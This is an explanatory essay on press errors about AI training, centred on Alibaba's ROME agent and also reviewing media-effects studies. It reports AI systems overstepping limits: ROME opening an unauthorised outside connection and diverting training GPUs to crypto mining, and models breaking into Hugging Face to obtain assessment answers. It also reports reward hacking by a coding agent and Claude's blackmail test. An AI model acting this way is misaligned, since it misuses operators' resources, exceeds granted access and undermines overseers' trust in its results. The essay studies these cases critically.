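The story comes from *Let It Flow*, a technical paper by Weixun Wang and 89 co-authors released on December 31, 2025. Most of the paper is about software for training agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other programs. The agent in the story, ROME, has 30 billion parameters and is built on Alibaba's Qwen model. Part of section 3.1.4, on safety data, describes the incident.

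Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic suggested attempts to probe the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in. But the violations recurred over several runs, always while the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions responsible. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

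The team says the prompts didn't request any of this and the tasks didn't require it. It comes closest to explaining the actions when it calls them "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" (RL is reinforcement learning). In that passage, the team doesn't mention a reward for mining or report that mining raised the agent's score. It also doesn't give the number of incidents or quote any of the agent's reasoning.

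### What earned ROME a reward

The paper's training sections are much more specific. The team took a pretrained Qwen model and trained it on about 500 billion more tokens, mostly programming tasks and reasoning. They also trained it on another 300 billion tokens recorded from stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude and a much larger Qwen, as they worked through tasks in closed-off test environments. The team then used supervised learning on roughly a million more examples. Up to this point, ROME had learned by imitation.

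For the reinforcement learning stage, the team kept about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from about 60,000 candidates. Each task came with automatic tests, which the agent could not see while it worked. The agent earned a positive reward only if its work passed all of them. This is a verifiable reward, like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's programming problems. When a task was too hard for the agent to solve by itself, the team also trained it to imitate some expert examples.

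A single run can involve dozens of actions, so the training procedure divides it into "chunks", each of which usually ends when the agent uses a tool. As in the training of Facebook's negotiating chatbots, earlier steps get less credit. If a successful run earned a reward of 1, and each chunk got nine-tenths of the credit of the chunk after it, the last chunk would get 1, the chunk five before it would get 0.59, and the chunk ten before it would get 0.35.

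Mining could affect the reward only by changing whether the agent's work passed the tests, and it is hard to see how it would. Mining uses computing power and produces coins, which would help only if the agent bought something useful with them. The team describes the mining as taking computing power away from training, and doesn't report that the agent spent any coins. Mining could even reduce the credit for useful work. If it added five chunks to the end of the run in the example, the step that would have got 0.59 would get 0.35.

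Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useless action by accident. If the agent mined during a run that passed its tests, training would reinforce the mining along with everything else the agent did in that run. But every successful run without mining makes mining slightly less likely. If mining has no effect on the tests, these two effects roughly cancel out over many runs.

The team's description also gives a small reason to doubt that training was teaching the agent to mine. A rewarded behaviour usually becomes more common as training continues, as self-checking did in R1-Zero, but the alerts about ROME recurred "with no clear temporal pattern". This is weak evidence without figures for how often the agent mined at each stage. The team could test this much better by comparing the scores of runs with and without mining on the same tasks.

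### From a side effect to a reward

Unlike the drone whose reward Colonel Hamilton described, ROME was real, and anyone could look up what it was rewarded for. Much of the coverage instead inferred the reward from ROME's behaviour.

The paper drew little attention for two months. Then Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted a screenshot of the passage about the incident on X, and the post got about 1.7 million views, according to a Forbes report cited by the technology site TechRound.

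Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* on 7 March. "Freed itself" suggests that the agent wanted to get out and succeeded. Its actions did reach beyond the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain them, but the team doesn't report that the model left Alibaba's servers or tried to. The article was more careful than its headline. It quoted the statement that the agent hadn't been prompted to mine, and it didn't claim that mining earned a reward. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, didn't claim that mining earned a reward either.

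The next day, The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) supplied a motive. It quoted the phrase about instrumental side effects, then explained it as "meaning" that the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. "Apparently" marks this as a guess, but "meaning" presents it as a paraphrase of the researchers. A day later, Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, gave almost the same motive in a sentence that began "Researchers confirmed". The researchers had confirmed only that nobody programmed the behaviour, but a reader could easily think they had confirmed the motive too.

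Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) brought in an older theory, "convergent instrumental goals". According to this theory, powerful AIs with very different missions will all tend to seek things such as survival and power, because these are useful for almost any mission. Semafor didn't say outright that ROME had such goals, but its short report offered no other explanation.

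Other outlets rejected the idea of a scheming machine and attributed the mining to reward instead. TechRound wrote that ROME did not "decide" to mine in a human sense, but had discovered that extra computing power and network access "improved its reward score". It introduced this claim with "To put it simply", as if restating the paper. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* likewise denied that ROME had made a conscious decision, then described mining as a way to achieve "a high-score or reward". Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quoted the incident passage accurately and at length. But it added, without attribution, that "it is thought" that reinforcement learning had encouraged actions that provided rewards and so steered the agent past its boundaries.

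It was sensible to avoid making ROME sound like a person with a plan. But "the agent mined because mining raised its score" is no more cautious than "the agent mined because it wanted money". Both are causal claims, and readers may be less likely to question the first because it sounds more technical.

The researchers' own wording encouraged the inference, because they wrote that the behaviour emerged "under RL optimization", which can sound as if something had rewarded it. But an agent in training also does many things that earn no reward, because it has to try actions before it can learn which ones earn reward. If ROME made 16 attempts at each of its 2,000 tasks, a behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any attempt would occur about three times without any reward.

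SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned* said that ROME was exploring what its environment allowed and ended up doing something odd and unsafe. The article then called the behaviour "reward hacking", which it defined as finding a loophole that technically fits the objective. But mining cryptocurrency doesn't fit an objective of passing software tests. Wang and colleagues warn elsewhere in their paper that agents can learn to exploit badly written tests, but they don't say that this happened here.

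In two later cases, unlike this one, there is evidence of how the behavior would have raised the system's reward or score. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a coding agent that, during training, obtained the finished source code instead of solving the problem itself. The developers called this reward hacking, because the finished code would earn the reward. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which held the answers to a cybersecurity assessment they were taking. Those answers would have raised the models' score, although it came from an assessment and not from training.

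Imitation could also explain the mining. Live Science acknowledged that the trigger was unclear and suggested that ROME's training data might have included material about mining, which is plausible for a model trained on so much code. But the same article misread another part of the paper when it reported that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage". The team had written that its first warning came from the firewall, not from its training charts, and the alerts came from the training servers.

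heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* was more restrained about the cause and told readers that ROME's intended work was programming, which is a good clue to the real reward. It still wrote that the agent had "developed a mind of its own". It also said the researchers had ruled out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. They did write that the behaviour arose without explicit instruction, but they don't describe checking the files and pages the agent had read for hidden instructions.

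### The doubts on LessWrong

Some of the closest readings of the paper appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. The discussion there began with a post called *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, whose author wrote that the model "simply concluded" that money would help with its task. Commenters disputed both "confirmed" and "instrumental" in the title.

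One commenter asked whether the author was inferring a motive that the paper doesn't mention. The author replied that the researchers themselves had called the actions instrumental, and that people in their position would know what the word means for a model working towards a goal. Another commenter, quoting an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, answered that "instrumental" here could mean either that the agent mined as a step towards some goal or only that mining was a by-product of its use of tools.

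The second reading fits the paper better. A side effect is not normally a means to an end, and the team says the tasks did not require mining. The first reading is still possible, because an agent could wrongly expect money to help. Showing that this agent did would take evidence from its reasoning or its later actions.

The author's appeal to the researchers' expertise also assumes that they chose the word "instrumental" carefully. An employee of Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported that the software classified most of the paper as human-written but the passage about the incident as AI-written. One commenter objected that such detectors are unreliable and showed Pangram's software misclassifying a paragraph they had written by hand. Another, who said LessWrong uses Pangram, replied that the paragraph had opened with a stock chatbot phrase and that the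 software rarely makes this mistake. If an AI did draft the passage, "instrumental" may be weak evidence of what the researchers believed, though the incident could still have happened as described.

Another commenter questioned whether ROME was the agent involved. The paper describes the incident in the part about collecting data, before the part about training, and the team says it used the resulting safety data in "subsequent post-training". The team collected its examples by having several models perform tasks, so the agent that mined could have been one of ROME's teachers, such as Claude or the larger Qwen. In that case, ROME's reward wouldn't explain the mining, because a teacher's parameters don't change when it produces examples for another model.

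The main evidence against this is the passage's wording. The team matched the alerts to "RL traces" and wrote of behaviour arising "during iterative RL optimization", which suggests the model was still in training. An early version of ROME, in a trial run before the final training, would fit both the wording and the passage's placement. But the passage refers only to "the agent", so headline writers who named ROME were making an assumption, though a natural one.

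Others doubted that an AI was responsible. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, the alternatives included an employee using the model to mine, an outsider planting instructions, and a false account by the researchers. The post's author could not imagine a competent team missing the first two, and a commenter replied that they "absolutely" could. The match between the firewall alerts and the agent's logs is good evidence that the agent issued the commands, but weaker evidence about why, since an agent following planted instructions would leave a similar match.

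### An explanation posted on X

One commenter quoted what they called a follow-up from Alibaba, a post on X by an account named FutureLab2025. The post's ID number dates it to 8 March. In the quoted part, the account says a model had the task of investigating unusually heavy processor use on a server and "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process.

If this is accurate, the model may have set up mining as an example of the problem it was investigating, since hidden mining is a common cause of unexplained processor use. The paper would still be right that the prompt didn't ask for mining, and the model would still have exceeded its instructions. But this would explain the mining without supposing that the model wanted money or had found a way to raise its score. Another LessWrong reader thought the follow-up suggested that a teacher model was simulating an attack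 for its student to investigate.

The post doesn't settle the matter. The commenter gave no evidence of who runs the account. The quoted explanation covers one task, although the alerts recurred over several runs, and doesn't account for the connection to an outside computer. The word "simulate" is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which says the agent actually used the team's processors for mining and raised the team's costs.

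Alibaba and Wang had not answered The Block's request for comment when it published its article. The team kept updating ROLL, the software it had used for ROME's reinforcement learning. Its announcements from January to June 2026 cover the paper's release, new features and another paper, but not the mining.

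## How the errors differ and where they start

Reporters supplied most of ROME's supposed motive, with some help from the developers' vague wording. In other cases, they repeated what a company, a colonel or a campaigner had said. In the table, "more" marks errors that made a system look more autonomous than it was, and "less" marks errors that made it look simpler.

| Case | What people reported | What the record shows | Where the error started | Apparent autonomy | Corrected? |
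|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | It taught itself Go without human help | It used no human games, but people supplied the rules, reward, search and network design | Developer, then headline writers | More | No known correction |
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | They invented a language, so Facebook shut them down | The reward ignored English; the researchers changed the training and carried on | Developer (the language), reporter (the shutdown) | More | Partly, by fact-checkers and some outlets |
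| OpenAI's robot hand, 2019 | It taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube | It learned the finger movements; an ordinary program chose the turns | Developer | More | The Washington Post ran a correction; OpenAI kept its title |
| ChatGPT's chemistry and PaLM's Bengali, 2023 | Nobody had trained these skills | Both models learned them from text in their training data | Campaigners, then a senator (chemistry); TV correspondent (Bengali) | More | No; the senator called his wording shorthand |
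| The Air Force drone, 2023 | It killed its operator in a simulation to earn points | There was no drone and no simulation | Official | More | Yes, within a day |
| Chatbots as next-word predictors, 2024–26 | They only predict the next word | This is true of pretraining, but later training rewards whole answers | No single origin; researchers say it too | Less | Rarely treated as an error |
| Claude's blackmail test, 2025–26 | Claude threatened an engineer; later, that it had learned this from science fiction | The office was invented; Anthropic mainly blamed a gap in safety training | Headline writers (the threat), developer's short post (the explanation) | More in 2025, unclear in 2026 | No known correction |
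| ROME, 2026 | It mined cryptocurrency to gain resources or raise its score | Its reward came from passing software tests; the cause is unknown | Reporters | More if it had a plan, less if it followed a score | No known correction |

A developer's own words contributed to at least five of these errors, counting the vague phrase about ROME. Five of the eight clearly made a system look more autonomous, and only the next-word description clearly made one look simpler. But these cases are included because they became notorious, and a story about a runaway machine attracts more attention than a description of a chatbot, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often AI coverage goes wrong or in which direction.

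Corrections came fastest when someone could deny a claim outright. For example, the Air Force could say it had never run the reported simulation. But "AlphaGo Zero taught itself" is partly true, so an editor had no single false statement to retract.

### Six kinds of error

The most common error is leaving out human choices, such as Anthropic's decisions about what went into Claude's safety training. Journalists can also leave out their own choices. In The Gradient, Gary Marcus describes The Economist's 2019 interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The magazine called the answers "unedited", but it had picked each one from five options, partly for coherence and humour. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the interview on Twitter and later corrected himself, but by Marcus's count the praise got about 75 times as many retweets as the correction.

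The robot hand is the clearest case of press reports crediting learning with something that people had programmed. This error is usually easy to check for if the developer explains what each part of the system does.

A claim that a skill was absent from the training data is also easy to check, but only if the developer has published a description of the data. Google had published one for PaLM, but OpenAI had not for ChatGPT.

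Some reports described a hypothetical or a test as if it were training. A reader of the coverage of Colonel Hamilton's drone or Claude's blackmail could conclude that a machine had learned from the events in the story.

The reports on ROME inferred a reward from behaviour, but imitation, a prompt or a chance action during training can also produce odd behaviour. The inference is tempting because it is sometimes right. Someone who guessed in early 2026 that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded its models for mentioning goblins would have been correct. OpenAI compared the scores of answers with and without mentions of the creatures before it blamed the reward, and nobody has published such a comparison for ROME.

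The remaining error is to mistake one stage of training for the whole, which can make a system seem more or less autonomous than it is. A chatbot sounds like a phone keyboard's autocomplete when people describe only its pretraining. Those who described only the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 made it sound as if the model had learned to reason with "no humans required".

### Do newsrooms create the errors?

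One explanation is that reporters have little time, editors want clicks, and no outlet wants to be the only one without the story. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto said that the system "rewards what's new to the marketplace" and that reporters rarely return to check whether a product worked. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, described a "swarming effect", in which journalists follow whatever fills their social media feeds.

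Coverage of the Facebook chatbots fits this explanation well. Pacheco (2024), in *Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 17 English-language stories about them from the summer of 2017. More than half appeared on 31 July or 1 August, over six weeks after Facebook published the research. The experiment was no more alarming than in June, but by then other outlets were running the story.

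Pacheco also found that about a third of the 17 stories had headlines more sensational than the balanced text beneath them. One was the BBC's "The 'creepy Facebook AI' story", though its quotation marks could equally suggest that the BBC was sceptical. In such a small sample, a few judgements like this make a large difference to the proportion. The study also misdescribes the training by calling the system a GPT, or "generative pre-trained transformer". Facebook's chatbots had no pretraining, so academics who study press errors can make the same kind of mistake.

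There is much broader evidence about headlines. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how far a sentence treats a piece of technology as a person. They hid the technology's name and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

If "he", "she" and similar words have a total probability of 0.03 and "it" and similar words have 0.01, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun are equally probable.

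The team applied this to about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers, and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited some of those papers. The news text scored higher on average, both overall and in each of the ten largest research categories. It also scored higher than the abstracts of only the papers that the articles cited.

This supports the view that newsrooms add humanlike language, but such language is not always wrong. One high-scoring sentence in the study says that large language models "don't actually think", which is a warning against treating them as people. Headlines also have a different audience from abstracts, so some of the difference would remain even if every headline were accurate.

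### Do reporters pass on what sources say?

The other explanation is that reporters mostly repeat errors their sources have already made. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford examined 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published over eight months in 2018. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen report that most of the articles were tied to industry concerns and that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims. Nearly 60 per cent were about new products, announcements and initiatives.

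Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that 33 per cent of the unique sources in those articles came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. The institute's own press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, turned this into 33 per cent of articles being based on industry sources. An article can quote an executive alongside three academics, so the two figures measure different things. A reporter who trusted the release would have repeated an error that started at the institute.

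More recent studies have found less enthusiasm in the press. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published in the year to June 2022. Most contained no hype, and language about AI disappointing people was more common than grand promises. Where hype appeared, it was often in one or two sentences connected to someone with a stake in the product.

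The articles' tone differed greatly depending on whom they quoted. Of the 52 that quoted only people with a stake in the AI under discussion, 71 per cent mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12 per cent of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. The subject may explain some of this gap, since a reporter covering a product launch is likely to call the company, while one covering a surveillance scandal may look elsewhere. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still mainly stressed the AI's drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism.

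João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage was often tense and uncertain about AI's future but repeatedly treated AI's arrival as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies even when the papers weren't promoting their products.

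These studies weaken the idea that newspapers simply promote AI, but a pessimistic article can be just as wrong about a reward as an enthusiastic one. The researchers coded topics, sources and attitudes and did not compare claims with technical records, so the studies don't test whether newspapers described the training correctly.

### Following an exaggeration from paper to newspaper

Health research offers a more direct test. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They looked for claims that went beyond the paper. For example, if a paper reported that stressed people drink more wine and a newspaper said that wine causes stress, they checked whether the press release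 had already said so.

They looked for three types of exaggeration: advice to readers that was stronger than the paper's, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals or cells. Each type appeared in 33 to 40 per cent of the relevant press releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that contained exaggeration.

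| Type of exaggeration | Original: release exaggerated | Original: release did not | Repeat: release exaggerated | Repeat: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims barely changed. The link for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suggest this may be because advice is hard to code. For example, a press officer who adds a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would count as exaggerating if the warning wasn't in the paper.

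In the original study, 92 news stories followed releases with exaggerated causal claims and 169 followed releases without them. Applying the percentages gives about 75 exaggerated stories in the first group and 30 in the second. So about 70% of the exaggerated stories followed exaggerated releases, and newsrooms probably added the exaggeration in the rest.

This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, because reporters who read the same paper could have exaggerated it in the same way. But Sumner and colleagues cite other evidence that press releases are the main source of science news. They don't blame press officers, because scientists usually help draft the releases and approve them.

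The two studies also test whether editors reward exaggeration by giving exaggerated releases more coverage. In the original study, 57 per cent of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the repeat, the figures were 57 and 56 per cent. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so exaggeration may increase coverage in some places.

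Sumner and colleagues used the research paper as their baseline, which would miss some of the most important AI errors. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper had "Without Human Knowledge" in its title, so a newspaper that repeated the phrase would have scored as accurate. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, checked the papers' abstracts for "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Of 41 trials, 17 had spin in the abstract, and in 16 of those the same spin reached the press release and the news. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin had a press release with spin. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles what happened with AlphaGo Zero.

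### Names that mislead the people who choose them

Sources can also spread an error that they sincerely believe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this argument in 1976, long before any of the eight cases. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he objected to researchers who named parts of their programs after human abilities. In a passage reprinted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he writes that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself."

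McDermott recommended renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between the labels HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second label is changed to G1073, the program works exactly as before but no longer seems to know anything about happiness.

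The test works well on the word "reward". "ROME mined cryptocurrency because mining raised its reward" sounds like an explanation because people do things for rewards. If the sentence says "mining raised G0034" instead, the reader has to ask what G0034 is. It is a score for passing software tests, which mining had no obvious way to raise.

AI researchers have not taken McDermott's advice. Cheng and colleagues found that anthropomorphic language in research abstracts had risen over about 15 years, while the increase in news headlines was not statistically significant. Abstracts about language models were more anthropomorphic than others. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extends their method and counts abstracts with at least one sentence in which a human pronoun fits better than "it". Among papers that mention large language models, the share with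 such an abstract rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024.

Some of these words would be hard to give up. "Learn" is among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, and it is part of the name "machine learning". McDermott's argument is also weaker against a system that performs well, because a program called G0034 would still be impressive if it beat the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Changing names would not have prevented the mistake 60 Minutes made, which was about PaLM's training data.

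### What each explanation accounts for

More of these errors started with sources than with newsrooms. DeepMind, OpenAI, Colonel Hamilton and the campaigners whom Senator Murphy relied on had all said something misleading before a reporter repeated it or a politician tweeted it. Newsrooms more likely introduced the errors in the Facebook shutdown story, the 2025 headlines about Claude and the motive given to ROME.

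A reporter can be right even when the source is misleading. VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review covered the same robot hand, but only VentureBeat named the program that chose the turns. A good source still helps, since most reporters who had OpenAI's full account of the goblins explained the reward correctly.

A university and a reporter can also both misstate the same fact. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a study of how computing researchers deal with the press, describes a university press release that wrongly said the US Department of Defense had funded a project. The university retracted the claim, and a reporter called to ask about it. According to the researcher involved, the reporter was told the truth on the record but apparently published the false claim anyway, and it stayed in the international news for days.

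Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hype in Journalism*, likewise trace hype to journalists' habits, digital platforms and the technology industry together.

### How common are such errors?

No published study appears to have measured how often news stories misstate an AI system's training. Researchers have measured other kinds of error in health news. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* describes 130 health stories highlighted by Google News, 88 per cent of which contained at least one instance of spin. The researchers didn't determine whether the spin came from the journalists or the papers.

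The closest figures for AI come from Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*. They matched findings from papers in four fields with the same findings in news stories or tweets, and paid people with relevant degrees to compare them. In computer science, 43.5 per cent of the reports sounded more certain than the paper, the highest share of the four fields. Some of these were also among the 18.5 per cent that made a stronger causal claim than the paper. About 43 per cent of the reports were more general than the paper, the lowest share of the four.

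These figures are probably too high for science reporting as a whole, because the team left out pairs whose report was almost identical to the paper. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement on certainty in computer science was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Fewer than 170 pairs were from that field, and the percentages combine news with tweets.

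Wührl and colleagues also measured how stories report results, which is separate from whether they describe training correctly. A story could exaggerate a result's certainty and still describe the reward correctly, or report every result cautiously and still wrongly say that the model had never seen Bengali.

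## What the errors do to public and policymaker beliefs

A full count of the errors in news stories would not show what readers came to believe. Critics of headlines like "AI taught itself" often assume that readers come away believing that machines have a will of their own, and that this belief then influences policy. That worry rests on three claims: that people hold false beliefs about how developers train AI systems, that press wording helps cause those beliefs, and that the beliefs change what people think about risk or what politicians do about it. Surveys support the first claim. Experiments on the second have given mixed results, and there is very little evidence about the third.

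### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the full data. Eighty-six per cent of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

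| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is it doing when it answers? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing what words should come next | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
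| | Passing on an answer that a person writes | 6% |

Random guessing among the four answers to the second question would have been right 25 per cent of the time, so the public did hardly better than chance. Among regular chatbot users, 27 per cent answered correctly and 44 per cent believed in the database.

The popular wrong answers describe a machine that people filled in advance with rules, scripts or facts. They make a chatbot seem less autonomous than it is, while most of the errors in the eight cases made the system seem more autonomous. This is some evidence that stories about self-taught machines don't dominate what people believe. But "it taught itself" was not among the answers Mishra lists, so the poll can't show how many people would have chosen it.

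The poll's correct answers are also incomplete. A chatbot writes by guessing the next word, but none of the answers includes the rewards that shape its guesses. The 23 per cent who said that people typed in answers were partly right about post-training, which usually includes worked examples.

User studies cited in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) found the same confusion, with people mistaking a chatbot's writing for a search. The paper also cites nationally representative surveys in which people came to see AI as more humanlike over time. Press wording need not be the reason for that change, because chatbots have become much better at conversation.

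Beliefs about chatbots probably affect what people think about AI in general. In February, Pew Research Center asked American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About three in ten named chatbots, the most common answer.

None of these surveys shows where the beliefs came from. The eight cases include no story about a chatbot looking up its answers, so the most common false belief in the Searchlight poll probably has another source, such as people's long experience with search engines.

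### Changing the verbs

Researchers have to give similar people different texts to find out whether wording causes beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests YouTube videos, and made two versions of each that differed in humanlike language but not in facts. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other had "the mechanisms behind them".

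In the main comparison, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of one version. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that humanlike wording makes no difference, and the remaining outcome was inconclusive.

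The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, including how much responsibility people gave developers. But it was inconclusive on the AI's own responsibility and the danger of losing control, the two beliefs that a phrase like "decided for itself" seems most likely to change.

Another 97 people read articles that openly warned about AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the evidence on society was far stronger. Reading can therefore change people's minds within an hour. But even these articles didn't clearly change beliefs about losing control of AI. A change was harder to detect there because the group was small and the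 researchers asked different questions on that subject before and after.

Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. If so, their main result is reassuring about verbs such as "learned" and "decided", but much less so about most of the errors in the eight cases, which changed the substance. For example, "The drone killed its operator in a simulation" would still be false if a reporter removed its humanlike words.

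Their readers were also unusually careful. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, while many people see only a headline. And they measured opinions immediately after a single session, so they can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years of similar headlines.

### Changing the message

A stronger treatment did change what people believed about chatbots. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided 470 participants into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions, and the fourth saw no video. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling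 tired.

People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference was larger for the capacities the researchers grouped as emotional (2.15 compared with 1.62), though both ratings were near the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. People who heard that a chatbot had some humanlike qualities apparently inferred that it had others. A second study with 604 people nine months later had the same result.

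These findings are compatible with Hou's, since Chen and colleagues changed the main message of each video, while Hou and colleagues changed the language and kept the message. Neither team varied a claim about training, and all three of Chen's videos contained the same introduction to how language models learn from data. Nobody appears to have compared readers of "the program taught itself" with readers of "the program learned from a reward its designers wrote", which would be the most direct test of how the errors in the eight cases affect beliefs.

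Some people may be easier to influence than others. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital. One version described Dr. A.I. as making an error when it recommended the cure, while the other described it more as an instrument of the company that built it.

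On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second, which is practically no difference. The researchers found an effect only when they took experience with AI into account, with less experienced students holding the AI more responsible when they read the first version. The same kind of analysis suggested that the first version reduced how responsible students held the company, but the company's plain average was slightly higher in that version (72.1, compared with 69.3 in the second). The result justifies a larger study but is not strong evidence by itself.

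The same paper reviews earlier research on robots that fits the idea that experience matters. Factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when they read that "Paul" waits patiently through the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" is in idle mode. Technology students showed no such effect, though the two studies used somewhat different methods. In a dissertation on the same question, Petersen (2025) used eye tracking and found that after reading about AIs as agents, people more easily processed sentences that paired an AI with a verb that normally takes a living subject. Such wording can affect how someone reads the next sentence, even if it doesn't change their opinion of AI policy.

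### Who gets the blame

Critics worry that phrases like "taught itself" hide the people responsible, because they leave out the developer. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes this argument about law. The phrase "AI makes a decision" in a statute can blur the difference between a program producing an output and an official choosing to act on it. People chose the program's data and objective and decided where to use it. The commentary offers no experiment showing that humanlike wording has let a company escape liability, but the concern has some basis, since some companies have already argued that they are not legally responsible for what their AIs tell people.

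Brookings also states without qualification that these systems have no intent. That may be correct, but it doesn't follow from people having chosen the objective. A company can be fully responsible for training a system whether or not the system ends up pursuing its own goals.

Whether blaming an AI reduces the blame people receive seems to depend on how researchers ask. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises a study by Joo, which found that people who see an AI as having a humanlike mind blame it more. When they had to divide the blame, they gave less to the company. When they rated each party separately, they did not blame the company less.

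The first result is partly arithmetic, because if someone divides 100 points of blame and raises the AI's share from 20 to 40, the other parties have to lose 20 points between them. When people rate each party separately, they can blame the AI more without blaming the company less. A court that divides damages may be doing something similar to dividing points, while a voter deciding whether to regulate AI companies is probably closer to rating each party separately.

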